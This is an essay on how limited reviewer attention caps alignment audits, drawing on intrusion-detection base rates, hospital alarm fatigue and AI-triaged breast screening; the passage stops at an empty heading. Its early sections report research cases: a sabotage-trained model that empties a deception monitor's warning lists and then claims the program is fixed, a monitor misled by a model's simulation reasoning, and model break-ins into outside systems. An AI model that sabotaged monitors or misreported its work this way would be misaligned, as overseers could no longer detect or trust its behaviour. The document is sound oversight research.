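# Reviewer attention as the limit on high-recall alignment audits

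## How review can limit what an audit finds

An alignment audit is a systematic search for signs that an AI model behaves, or is disposed to behave, against the intentions of its developers or users. Auditors may look for these signs in the model's conversations, its actions when operating a computer, the tasks its developers trained it on, or the numerical activity inside it. According to *Spilling the Beans* (2025), a paper on training models to report their own objectives, Marks and colleagues introduced the term in 2025 for an investigation into whether "a seemingly well-behaved model" is pursuing hidden misaligned objectives. Usage has since widened, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any investigation of hidden or unintended behaviour. Its 56 test models, built for practising such investigations, have planted habits that range from flattering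 the user to quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests.

AI companies audit their strongest models before release. Much of the search for problems is now automated, but judging the results is less so. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, audited Claude Opus 4 in 2025. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which the company published afterwards, says that audits take a great deal of researchers' time and that nobody can be sure an audit caught everything. Each difficulty makes the other worse, because a wider search catches more problems but also produces more material to review. One of the company's automated agents held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel with test models and found 7 of the 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in them, but it also produced many potentially concerning transcripts, all of which a person then had to read. If reviewers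 are already short of time, widening the search can reduce the number of problems that anyone confirms.

### From screen to repair

Getting from raw material to a corrected fault takes five stages, and a single transcript can illustrate most of them. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic, mixed them with two benign versions, and asked a human auditor to tell which were which. In one transcript, a user asks the model to fix a crashing program that monitors the outputs of other AI models for signs of deception and self-preservation. The model deletes the lists of warning patterns, so the program can no longer detect anything, and reports that the program is fixed.

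The *screen* is the automated first stage, which goes through every item and marks some for closer review. Each marked item is a *flag*. In this experiment, an automated agent generated about 2,100 transcripts and scored them for qualities such as misaligned or bizarre behaviour. The monitor transcript scored high, which made it a flag. *Triage* is the ordering or sorting of flags, which determines whether anyone looks at them, who does, and when. The auditor had two hours and found most of the incriminating transcripts by going through those with the highest scores. *Review* is the close reading of flags. A reviewer of the monitor transcript has to open the two edits, see that both functions now return empty lists, and compare this with the cheerful message at the end. The reviewer may be a person or an *AI reviewer*, a language model that judges, filters or ranks flagged material.

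*Adjudication* is the final judgement that a flag is real or false. It can be difficult. The monitor had crashed for lack of memory, and deleting the lists does fix that in a sense, so the deletion could look like a legitimate fix. The auditor compared such transcripts with others from the same models and put the chance that the saboteurs were trying to sabotage the company above 97%. *Repair* is the action taken after a case is confirmed. Here the auditor "would try hard to block broad deployment" of the model. Other flags call for smaller repairs. For example, a screen may flag a training environment (a task with automatic scoring on which a model practises) because the scoring rewards cheating. The environment's owner then has to rewrite the task or its scoring before anyone trains on it again.

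### Why most flags are false

*Recall*, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of real cases that a stage catches. *Precision* is the share of flags that are real cases. A screen usually has a threshold, and lowering it raises recall but reduces precision, because the screen catches more of the real cases but also flags many more that aren't real.

The clown example comes from a 2000 paper on computer security, Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Axelsson showed that precision depends heavily on *prevalence*, the share of all items that are real cases, which has nothing to do with the quality of the screen. He began with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, both for the sick and for the healthy, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy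 are so numerous that 1% of them far outnumber the sick. People who neglect prevalence when they judge such a result commit the base-rate fallacy.

The general relation is Bayes' theorem, which in the terms used here reads:

precision = (prevalence × recall) ÷ (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the screen flags by mistake. Axelsson applied the relation to a hypothetical small office network that writes 1,000,000 log records a day, or 100,000 events of ten records each, of which two are intrusions. Suppose the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only one harmless event in 100,000. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are true, is about 66%. If it catches 70% of intrusions, which Axelsson thought more realistic, precision falls only to 58%. But if it raises a false alarm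 on one harmless event in 1,000, it produces about 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones, so precision is about 2% even if it catches every intrusion. When real cases are this rare, precision depends mainly on the false-positive rate and very little on recall. Axelsson called the false-alarm rate the "limiting factor" for intrusion detection.

Axelsson assumed that the office had one security officer, who had other duties and could respond to relatively few alarms. Checking a hundred alarms a day might be just possible, but Axelsson worried that the officer would learn that an alarm almost never means anything and stop trying. This could happen even when there was time to investigate every alarm. Low precision would thus take up the officer's time and also make the officer less attentive. The loss of time follows from arithmetic, but the loss of attention has weaker support. Axelsson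 had no experiments on it from computer security and relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. According to a later paper, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, acting on every signal is costly because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

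Axelsson also compared the requirement with published tests of detectors, several of which had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high. Those detectors are long obsolete, but Axelsson's expectation that faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions readily applies to AI models, which produce enormous numbers of transcripts. Prevalence in an alignment audit can be far lower than in the office Axelsson imagined. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude models had broken into outside computer systems. The search found four incidents involving seven model runs in total, or about one run in 69 million. Prevalence depends on what the auditors count as a case, and milder misbehaviour is much more common.

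### Effective recall

Precision matters to an audit because reviewers have limited time. *Reviewer capacity* is the number of flags that the available reviewers can judge properly in a given period. Once the flags outnumber it, some go unread, and a real case in an unread flag is as lost as one that the screen never marked. The quantity of interest is therefore *effective recall*, the share of all real cases that the whole pipeline confirms:

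effective recall = screen recall × share of real flags reviewed × reviewer recall

A real case is confirmed only if the screen flags it, someone reviews the flag, and the reviewer recognises it. Each factor is the share of real cases that pass one of these steps, out of those that passed the earlier steps, so multiplying the factors gives the share of real cases that are confirmed.

In a hypothetical audit of 1,000,000 transcripts, 100 are real cases. A loose screen with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 95 of the real cases and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless transcripts, or 10,094 in all. Each review takes 10 minutes, so in the 200 hours available, reviewers can judge 1,200 flags. The flags are unranked, so reviewers in effect choose which ones to read at random. They read 11.9% of the flags, which on average include about 11 of the 95 real cases. Reviewers recognise 80%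 of the real cases they read, so they confirm about 9. A ranking that placed real cases near the top would improve this result.

A stricter screen has a recall of only 70%, but a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It misses 30 real cases before review begins, while the loose screen misses 5.

| | Loose screen | Strict screen |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases flagged | 95 | 70 |
| Harmless transcripts flagged | 9,999 | about 1,000 |
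| All flags | 10,094 | about 1,070 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 6.5% |
| Hours needed to review every flag | 1,682 | 178 |
| Share of flags reviewed in 200 hours | 11.9% | 100% |
| Real cases reviewed | about 11 | 70 |
| Real cases confirmed | about 9 | 56 |
| Effective recall | 0.95 × 0.119 × 0.80 = 9% | 0.70 × 1 × 0.80 = 56% |

With the same reviewers, one screen leads to six times as many confirmed cases as the other, even though it misses six times as many. Anyone who compared only the screens' recall would have chosen the one that leads to fewer confirmed cases.

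If anything, the comparison favors the loose screen, because it assumes 80% reviewer recall for both screens even though only about one in 106 of the loose screen's flags is a real case, compared with about one in 15 of the strict screen's. If Axelsson was right about how false alarms affect attention, the loose screen's reviewers would have lower recall. If their recall fell to 60%, they would confirm about 7 cases.

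Because real cases are rare, even a low error rate among reviewers can also produce many false confirmations relative to real ones. Suppose reviewers mistakenly confirm 1% of the harmless flags they read. Under the loose screen, they read nearly 1,190 harmless flags and wrongly confirm about 12, so the confirmed cases include more false ones than real ones. Under the strict screen, they confirm about 10 false cases and 56 real ones. This is one reason to keep adjudication separate from the first reading and hold it to a higher standard of proof.

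### Finding the binding constraint

The *binding constraint* of a pipeline is the only stage where adding capacity would increase the number of real cases found. The term comes from economics and operations research. Identifying the binding constraint helps auditors avoid the natural mistake of improving whichever stage is easiest to improve.

An audit team can test whether reviewer capacity is the binding constraint by adding reviewer hours, changing nothing else, and seeing whether confirmed cases rise. Under the loose screen, a second 200 hours would raise the total from about 9 confirmed cases to about 18. If engineers perfected the screen's recall and left its false-positive rate at 1%, reviewers would confirm about half a case more. If reviewers never missed a real case that they read, they would confirm about two more. These gains are not zero because the pipeline's factors multiply,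 so the definition of a binding constraint holds only approximately. Halving the screen's false-positive rate would help about as much as doubling the hours, because it would nearly double the share of flags that reviewers reach. Even when reviewer capacity is the binding constraint, the easiest remedy may therefore be to improve the screen.

Under the strict screen, the same test gives the opposite result. Reviewers finish all the flags with 22 hours to spare, so more hours would add no confirmed cases. Raising the screen's recall from 70% to 80% without adding false positives would add 8.

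Adding reviewer capacity can also change what limits the audit. The loose screen catches up with the strict one at about 1,240 reviewer hours and leads to 76 confirmed cases at 1,682 hours, when its reviewers, like the strict screen's, have no flags left to read. Whether a screen is too loose therefore depends on reviewer capacity as well as on the screen, so a company that doubled its reviewing staff or gave part of the reading to AI reviewers would have to reassess its screen.

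The test can mislead if it adds too few hours. Twenty extra hours under the loose screen would yield 0.9 confirmed cases on average, and about two times in five they would yield none. An auditor who found none might conclude that more review would not help, even though nearly nine-tenths of the flags were still unread. The test also requires that the added hours go to flags similar to those already read. If triage put the most suspicious flags first, the next batch will yield fewer confirmed cases per hour than the average so far.

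### Rival limits

If more hours of review turn up no new cases, or too few to matter, something other than review time is limiting what the audit finds. The limit has four main possible causes, and Anthropic's 2026 publications include an example of each.

*Coverage* is the share of the relevant material that reaches the screen. The formula for effective recall omits it, counting only real cases among the items screened. If only half of the real cases reached the screen, an audit would have to halve the result. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models after scanning about 141,000 transcripts from tests of hacking ability. The automated search that gathered those transcripts missed a set that should have been included. Staff came across the missing set in August, while assembling material for an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident in it. More review in July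 would not have uncovered that incident, because its transcripts were not among those gathered.

A *blind screen* receives a real case but fails to flag it, for a reason that applies to every case of that kind. When Anthropic later tested new monitors on the incidents, those that read a model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed the most serious of the four, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. The model had reasoned, against considerable evidence, that it was inside a simulation, and the monitor accepted that reasoning. Blindness of this sort is hard to notice from the output because, as Axelsson pointed out, when real cases are rare, the absence of an alarm is almost always correct, whatever the detector's recall. In the imagined office, a detector that missed every intrusion would still be right about 99.998% of the events it didn't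 flag. To find out what a screen misses, auditors have to search the unflagged items or plant known cases in the stream.

*Reviewer error* means that a reviewer dismisses a real flag or draws the wrong conclusion from the evidence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers in some cases dismissed flagged training environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. AI reviewers make comparable mistakes. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI investigator summaries of conversations with a model that had a planted tendency to grow increasingly peppy over a conversation. The summaries explicitly described the rising enthusiasm, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and missed the planted behaviour. Extra hours reduce reviewer error only if they are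 used for second opinions or slower reading. If reviewers use them to check more flags, they will make errors at the same rate.

*Slow repair* differs because it does not affect the number of confirmed cases. Anthropic reports that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. A human had to adjudicate each flagged environment, and faults began to outpace the staff's ability to filter or fix them. In April the company froze changes to these environments for about a month while it rebuilt the process. Review and repair were both under strain, and the published account does not separate their contributions. The distinction still matters because, when repair is the bottleneck, adding reviewers raises the number of confirmed cases, so reviewer attention passes the test for a binding constraint. Meanwhile, models keep training in the faulty environments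 and the list of things to fix grows. An audit team that wants to catch this has to count repaired cases as well as confirmed ones.

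## Hospital monitor alarms

Axelsson had only indirect evidence that false alarms wear down attention, but hospitals have since produced much more. A bedside monitor acts as a screen, measuring a patient continuously and sounding an alarm when something might be wrong. Nurses are the reviewers, and they decide which alarms to answer while doing the rest of their work.

The monitor tracks the heart's electrical activity, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen saturation. An alarm sounds if any of these stays outside its limits for a few seconds. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* (Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues, 2018) describes an intensive care unit where the standard limits for heart rate were 50 and 120 beats a minute and the oxygen alarm sounded below 88%. Software also checks for dangerous heart rhythms, and technical alarms warn of loose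 sensors or a noisy signal.

Hospitals choose alarm limits that miss little, because a missed cardiac arrest can kill the patient, while a false alarm sends a nurse on a short walk. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (2016) describes a randomised trial of a less sensitive limit in a recovery ward, where patients wake after surgery. Lowering the oxygen limit from 90% to 85% led to 61% fewer alarms, but the share of patients who spent more than a minute with truly low oxygen rose from 2% to 6%.

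### How many alarms matter

The largest count in that review comes from the University of California, San Francisco, where researchers stored every alarm from five adult intensive care units for the 31 days of March 2013. The monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

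Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six serious heart rhythms against the full recordings and judged 88.8% of them false. About a third of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, were false, compared with 97% of those for one kind of slow rhythm. Some false alarms had trivial causes, such as a patient brushing their teeth, which can shake the electrodes and produce a signal that looks like a lethal rhythm.

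A few patients accounted for a large share of the alarms. One produced 45% of all the alarms that the nurses checked, because the heartbeat signal was weak in most of the electrode readings and the software failed to use the one reading where it was clear. Another had a persistent irregular heartbeat and a heart rate averaging 130 to 135, just above the alarm limit of 130. Nobody changed the settings, and the monitor raised an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. The 88.8% figure therefore partly reflects a few settings that were poorly matched to the patients, and it might have been quite different in another month with other patients.

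An alarm can also be correct when no treatment is needed. For ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm, guidelines recommend treatment in hospital only if it causes symptoms and lasts at least 30 seconds. The researchers excluded one patient whose implanted device ended every episode. Of the remaining 168 true alarms for this rhythm, only 12 were for episodes that lasted 30 seconds. All 12 were life-threatening emergencies, so a 30-second wait before the alarm sounded would have been too long. A ten-second wait would have removed 85% of the true alarms and still caught all 12 emergencies.

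For this reason, many hospital researchers prefer to ask whether an alarm was *actionable*, meaning that someone needed to act on it. In the 2016 review, the share of actionable alarms ranged from under 1% to 36% across settings. The distinction matters for alignment audits too, because a transcript may contain the behaviour the screen looks for and still give nobody a reason to act.

### Slower responses

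In 2010 the press reported the death of a patient whose monitor had sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the heart stopped. No one working on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that *alarm fatigue* had contributed to the death. The term usually means that staff respond slowly to alarms, or ignore them, after hearing too many that required no action. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) note in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* that the field still has no agreed definition.

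Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, tried to measure the effect on real wards. They filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children over 210 hours. Half the sessions were in intensive care and half were on a general ward. Up to six cameras covered the monitor, the patient, and every door and window a nurse could look through. The equipment raised 5,070 alarms, and research assistants and physicians judged whether each was actionable, meaning that it led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have. Of the 2,445 alarms that concerned a patient's condition, 87.1% in intensive care and 99.0% on the ward were not actionable, yet three-quarters of those in intensive care were accurate readings of the child's state.

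The team then timed responses to 647 potentially critical alarms that went off while no clinician was in the room. For each one, they counted the non-actionable alarms from the same child in the previous two hours.

| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: minutes until half answered | Intensive care: minutes until three-quarters answered | Ward: minutes until half answered | Ward: minutes until three-quarters answered |
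|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.3 | 57.6 |

In intensive care, nurses responded more slowly with each step up in the number of non-actionable alarms. On the ward, the typical response time changed little, but the long waits became much longer. After 80 or more non-actionable alarms, a quarter of the critical ones went unanswered for nearly an hour. The groups with the most non-actionable alarms were small, with 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward, and their difference from the middle groups could be due to chance. The evidence for a difference between few alarms and many is stronger. With so few nurses, the study could not adjust for how busy each nurse was or how ill each child was.

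A larger study by the same group complicates the earlier findings. The researchers recorded 551 hours of care for 100 children by 38 nurses, and only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, where the filming took place, reports in its summary *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* that nurses took an average of seven minutes to respond across all alarms but under one minute for the actionable ones. The hospital takes this as a sign that nurses were very good at predicting which alarms would matter.

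If so, much of what looks like fatigue is good triage, and a slow average response is not evidence of missed emergencies. But 50 alarms is a small sample, and the measure may make the nurses look better at triage than they are. A nurse who arrives while a child's oxygen is still low will treat it, so the alarm counts as actionable, but one who arrives after it has recovered may find nothing to do.

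Emergency departments show a similar pattern on a larger scale. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds, which rose by one second for every 128 extra alarms an hour. For less severe alarms, the median was 132 seconds and rose by one second for about every five extra alarms an hour. Staff seem to have let the less severe alarms wait when alarms were more frequent. Part of the difference in response times comes from the equipment, because a severe alarm keeps sounding until someone confirms it at the bedside, while a less severe one can stop by itself. The researchers also could not tell which alarms were true.

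### Desensitisation or workload

A nurse who responds slowly to alarms may be desensitised to them or may be busy. Desensitisation means that repeated exposure weakens the response to the alarm itself. If that is the cause, false alarms should slow nurses more than real ones do, and nurses should be slow even in quiet hours and for a while after the false alarms stop. If workload is the cause, real alarms should slow nurses as much as false ones, a second patient should slow them even if that patient's monitor is silent, and responses should recover as soon as the workload falls. Hiring more nurses would help with workload but would do little about desensitisation.

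Bonafide's first study fits either explanation, and the two are hard to separate in practice because alarms add to nurses' workload. At one children's hospital, nurses who had heard more than 40 alarms in the previous two hours rated their workload noticeably higher.

Some of the other evidence favours workload as the explanation for slow responses. On an adult surgical ward, Voepel-Lewis and colleagues found that nurses took about 58 seconds to respond to the patients with the most alarms and 42 to 45 seconds for the rest. This difference is small and only just statistically significant, and the study found no link between response time and exposure to false alarms. HealthExec reports that in the larger video study, nurses with a single patient responded in 3.5 minutes, while those with more patients took 10.6 minutes.

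Other results from the same study are harder to explain by workload. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded faster, as expected if years of false alarms reduce attention, although novices may also be worse at telling which alarms can wait. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*, nurses also responded faster if they had previously responded to an alarm for the same child that needed intervention. They seem to have learned that the child's alarms could be real. Responses also slowed with each hour of the shift, which is consistent with either explanation.

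*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) is the most direct attempt to separate desensitisation from cognitive overload, though it studied on-screen alerts. The paper uses "cognitive overload" to cover the complexity of work as well as its amount, and the effort of picking useful alerts out from useless ones. It followed 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City whose records system warned them about drug interactions and allergies and reminded them of recommended care, such as vaccinations. Over three and a half years, the system displayed about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts.

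The share of reminders that clinicians accepted was 30% lower for each additional reminder in a visit. About a quarter of reminders were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already seen them for the same patient within the year. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats was associated with 10% lower acceptance. Clinicians with more patients or more visits a year accepted about the same share of reminders as everyone else.

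To test for desensitisation, the team followed six newly introduced reminders, expecting acceptance to peak early and then decline. Only a flu vaccination reminder followed this pattern, and a more likely explanation than desensitisation is that many patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

Ancker and colleagues concluded that the data supported overload and gave no evidence of desensitisation. The conclusion about overload is more secure than the one about desensitisation. The test covered only six reminders, and the clinicians had used the same records system for years. If they were already tired of pop-ups in general, they might have been indifferent to a new one from its first day, so their responses would not have declined. In a randomised study that the paper cites, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did fall, from about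 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The team took the link with repetition as evidence of overload, but it would also appear if clinicians had learned that repeated reminders were rarely worth reading.

The workload finding also calls for caution, because visits per year are a poor measure of how rushed a clinician was on a given afternoon. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, but no one checked whether the ignored alerts deserved attention, and clinicians may have been right to reject many of them.

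Despite these problems, the evidence still supports the finding that people respond to a smaller share of alerts when more arrive together and when more of them repeat what they have already seen. It is not known whether their attention also declines over months in a way that a lighter load would not quickly restore.

### Cutting the number of alarms

Harlem Hospital Center in New York reduced alarms in its 20-bed adult intensive and coronary care units, aiming to bring response times under 60 seconds. Staff targeted heart monitors, infusion pumps and ventilators, the three noisiest kinds of device. Medical Xpress' *You rang?* (2017) reports that alarms fell from 4.5 to 1.3 per patient per hour within four months, but response times did not improve. The Hospitalist's *Alarm reductions don't improve ICU response times* reports that responses became slower. Afua Kunadu, who presented the project,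 thought it might take years to recondition clinicians to treat alarms as worth answering.

That is what desensitisation predicts, and it counts against the idea that the workload from alarms was slowing nurses down. It does not settle the matter, because the project only compared one hospital before and after, using 20-minute observations. At the lower alarm rate, 20 minutes with one patient would catch fewer than one alarm on average, so the later response times may come from few cases. The published accounts also don't give the share of the remaining alarms that were actionable. If staff removed real and false alarms in similar proportions, nurses had no new reason to respond faster.

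The 2016 review found eight studies of attempts to reduce alarms, and several reported large reductions. One hospital cut audible alarms by 89%, and alarms on a children's ward fell from 180 to 40 per patient-day. But most of the projects changed several things at once, so nobody can say which change worked, and only four of the studies met the reviewers' criteria for a lower risk of bias.

All four also reported patient outcomes. In the recovery-ward trial, more patients went short of oxygen. In another, an adult ward extended oxygen monitoring from a selected few patients to all of them, but made alarms harder to trigger by using wide limits and delays, which kept them to only four per patient-day. Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges, and transfers to intensive care fell by about half. This is the most encouraging result in the review, but the comparison was not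 randomised, and the extra monitoring may have contributed more than the low alarm rate.

Delaying alarms is attractive because so many are brief. In a newborn unit in Kenya, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) counted 565,413 alarms, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. But a delay would also postpone the warning of a sudden, severe fall in oxygen.

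Another approach is to fit the alarm limits to each patient, which would have silenced the San Francisco monitor that sounded 211 times an hour. Busy nurses often leave the limits unchanged. In *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units*, Fidler, Pelter and colleagues (2017) found that nurses had adjusted the limits for only 51% of the patients with heart-rate alarms. The first change came after a median of nearly 18 hours, and the changes were too small to reduce the alarms. Ruppel and colleagues tested software that suggests new limits once a nurse has silenced the same alarm five times in half an hour. The alarms it targeted fell by 4.7%, and fewer nurses reported seeing someone ignore an important alarm. The study had no control group, and some of its co-authors worked for the manufacturer.

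Making urgent alarms easier to recognise may shorten response times more than removing other alarms. AONL's *Alarm customization improves nurse response times* reports that nurses responded between 15% and 59% faster when researchers at Ohio State University added a distinctive tone and a spoken message to alarms that required immediate action.

More recent reviews have not changed this picture much. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) describes a project that shifted heart-rate and breathing alarm limits by 15% and cut non-actionable alarms by 43%, apparently without harm to patients. In *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026) found little direct evidence on whether staff in quieter units monitor patients any better, and they warn against assuming that fewer alarms mean less work for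 nurses. Hospitals are also adding wearable monitors, which produce alerts of their own. In *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026), 30 of 48 studies of these alerts reported mainly negative effects, and in some cases staff had switched the alarms off.

### From alarms to transcripts

Interruption is one of the main sources of trouble with hospital alarms. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) described dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart for some other purpose. Flagged transcripts avoid this problem because they wait in a queue until a reviewer opens them to judge them. They also don't change while they wait, so response time, which most of these studies measured, matters much less in an audit of past behaviour. It matters again if reviewers are watching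 a model at work and have to stop it before it does damage.

The hospital studies timed how long nurses took to arrive but seldom tested whether they then judged the patient correctly, and transcript review depends almost entirely on that judgement. The studies therefore lend some support to Axelsson's worry about attention, but they don't show how far reviewer recall falls when most flags are false. The real fall could be larger or smaller than the drop from 80% to 60% in the hypothetical audit. Reviewers may also miss real problems because those problems are rare, and breast screening offers better evidence on that.

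The findings on crowding and repetition should transfer more easily, since Ancker's clinicians were reading text on a computer. An audit team can group flags that share a cause, so that a reviewer judges the cause once instead of 500 times. The San Francisco count is a reason to look for such causes early. One training environment with an odd scoring rule might fill a queue with flags, much as one patient's weak heartbeat set off many alarms, and fixing the rule would save more reading than any general change in the threshold. But somebody needs protected time for this work. If the people who tune the screen also review its flags, they may put off the tuning, as the nurses did.

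Nurses also have advantages that transcript reviewers lack. They know their patients and usually find out within minutes whether an alarm was real, which may be how they learned to reach the serious ones in under a minute. A reviewer who dismisses a real case may never discover the mistake, and so has little chance to learn from it.

Hospitals also have ways to catch an alarm that one nurse misses. McLoone, McNamara and Jennings (2023), in *Observing sources of system resilience using in situ alarm simulations*, staged alarms for dangerously low oxygen on children's wards and identified several backups, including a second notification and help from colleagues. Shared responsibility can fail too. A physician in one of the Swedish departments said that when the nurse was away, others sometimes left an alarm sounding because they thought it was someone else's problem. Still, a sounding alarm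 gives everyone within earshot a chance to act. In an audit, once one reviewer has marked a transcript as harmless, nobody is likely to open it again unless the audit team has arranged a second reading.

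## Breast screening with AI-allocated reading

Breast screening is one field that does arrange a second reading. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, because a single reader misses more cancers. The second reading finds only about 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women, according to one meta-analysis, and it doubles the work in a specialty that many countries struggle to staff. A Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), tested whether radiologists could reserve the second reading for the women most likely to have cancer and read everyone else's mammogram once. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) describes the method and the interim results, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography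 screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

### One reader or two

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading. In the AI group, a program called Transpara first scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. Its developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations, with over 10,000 cancers marked from biopsy results. Mammograms that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those with a 10 went to two. The second reader could see the first one's verdict, as is usual in that region. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram in the same way but without AI.

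Readers in the AI group saw the score in their worklist and again beside the image. They first read the image on its own. If the score was 8 or higher, they looked again with marks over the suspicious spots. The program also labelled roughly the top 1% of mammograms, and the radiologists had instructions to call those women back for further tests unless the suspicion was obviously false. They could take difficult cases to a consensus meeting, and radiologists always made the decision.

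In audit terms, the program did the triage, and a radiologist still looked at every item. In the interim analysis, which covered about 40,000 women in the AI group, the cancers were unevenly distributed across the scores.

| AI score | Women | Readers per mammogram | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
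| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |
| Top 1% (included in 10) | 490 | 2 | 136 | about 4 |

### More cancers from fewer readings

Radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the control group. The researchers did not time the readings, but they estimated that at 50 mammograms an hour, the reduction saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work. Radiologists found more cancers in the AI group, 244 against 203, and the share of women they called back unnecessarily was 1.5% in both groups. The difference in cancers could still have been due to chance at that point, but it grew in the full trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, gives the final detection rates as 6.4 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group.

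The extra cancers can't have been found through extra readings because, consensus meetings aside, no mammogram in the AI group had more than the two readings it would have had in the control group. But readers in the AI group had more information: the scores, the marks and the instruction about the top 1%. The trial tested all of these together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. It is good evidence that the whole package works, but weaker evidence that moving the second reading caused the improvement.

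*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes two other prospective studies. In one, an AI system replaced one of the two radiologists, and detection was about the same. In the other, from Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, AI support raised detection by 13.8%. The review advises against using a pooled figure because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

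### Waiting for interval cancers

A woman whose mammogram looks clear has no biopsy, so nobody knows at the time whether the reading was right. The researchers therefore followed the women for at least two years to count *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Some of these cancers were not visible at screening, but in earlier studies 20% to 30% had highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. Interval cancers also tend to have a worse prognosis than those found at screening.

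There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group (roughly 82 cancers) and 1.76 in the control group (roughly 93), a difference of 12%. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and the 18% upper limit narrowly met that criterion. Although it included 106,000 women, the trial was too small to confirm a modest difference in interval cancers.

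Sensitivity, or recall, was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, a statistically significant difference. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom the radiologists correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both. The sensitivity figures match the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers, which appeared afterwards. The improvement comes mostly from finding more cancers at screening, since radiologists found about seven more there for each interval cancer avoided.

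The other six are harder to interpret. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet screening and follow-up together found about 8.0 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.8 in the control group. Some of the extra cancers may be slow-growing ones that the control group's next screening will find, and some may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman. The interim results included 60 in situ cancers, which have not invaded the surrounding tissue, in the AI group and 38 in the control group. Low-grade in situ cancers may never progress. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

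This also shows how easily a measured recall can be wrong. If the control group had as many cancers as the AI group, and all of them mattered, its radiologists caught about 63% of them rather than the published 74%. The published figure leaves out cancers that the radiologists missed and that did not come to light in the following two years.

### Why reviewers miss rare cases

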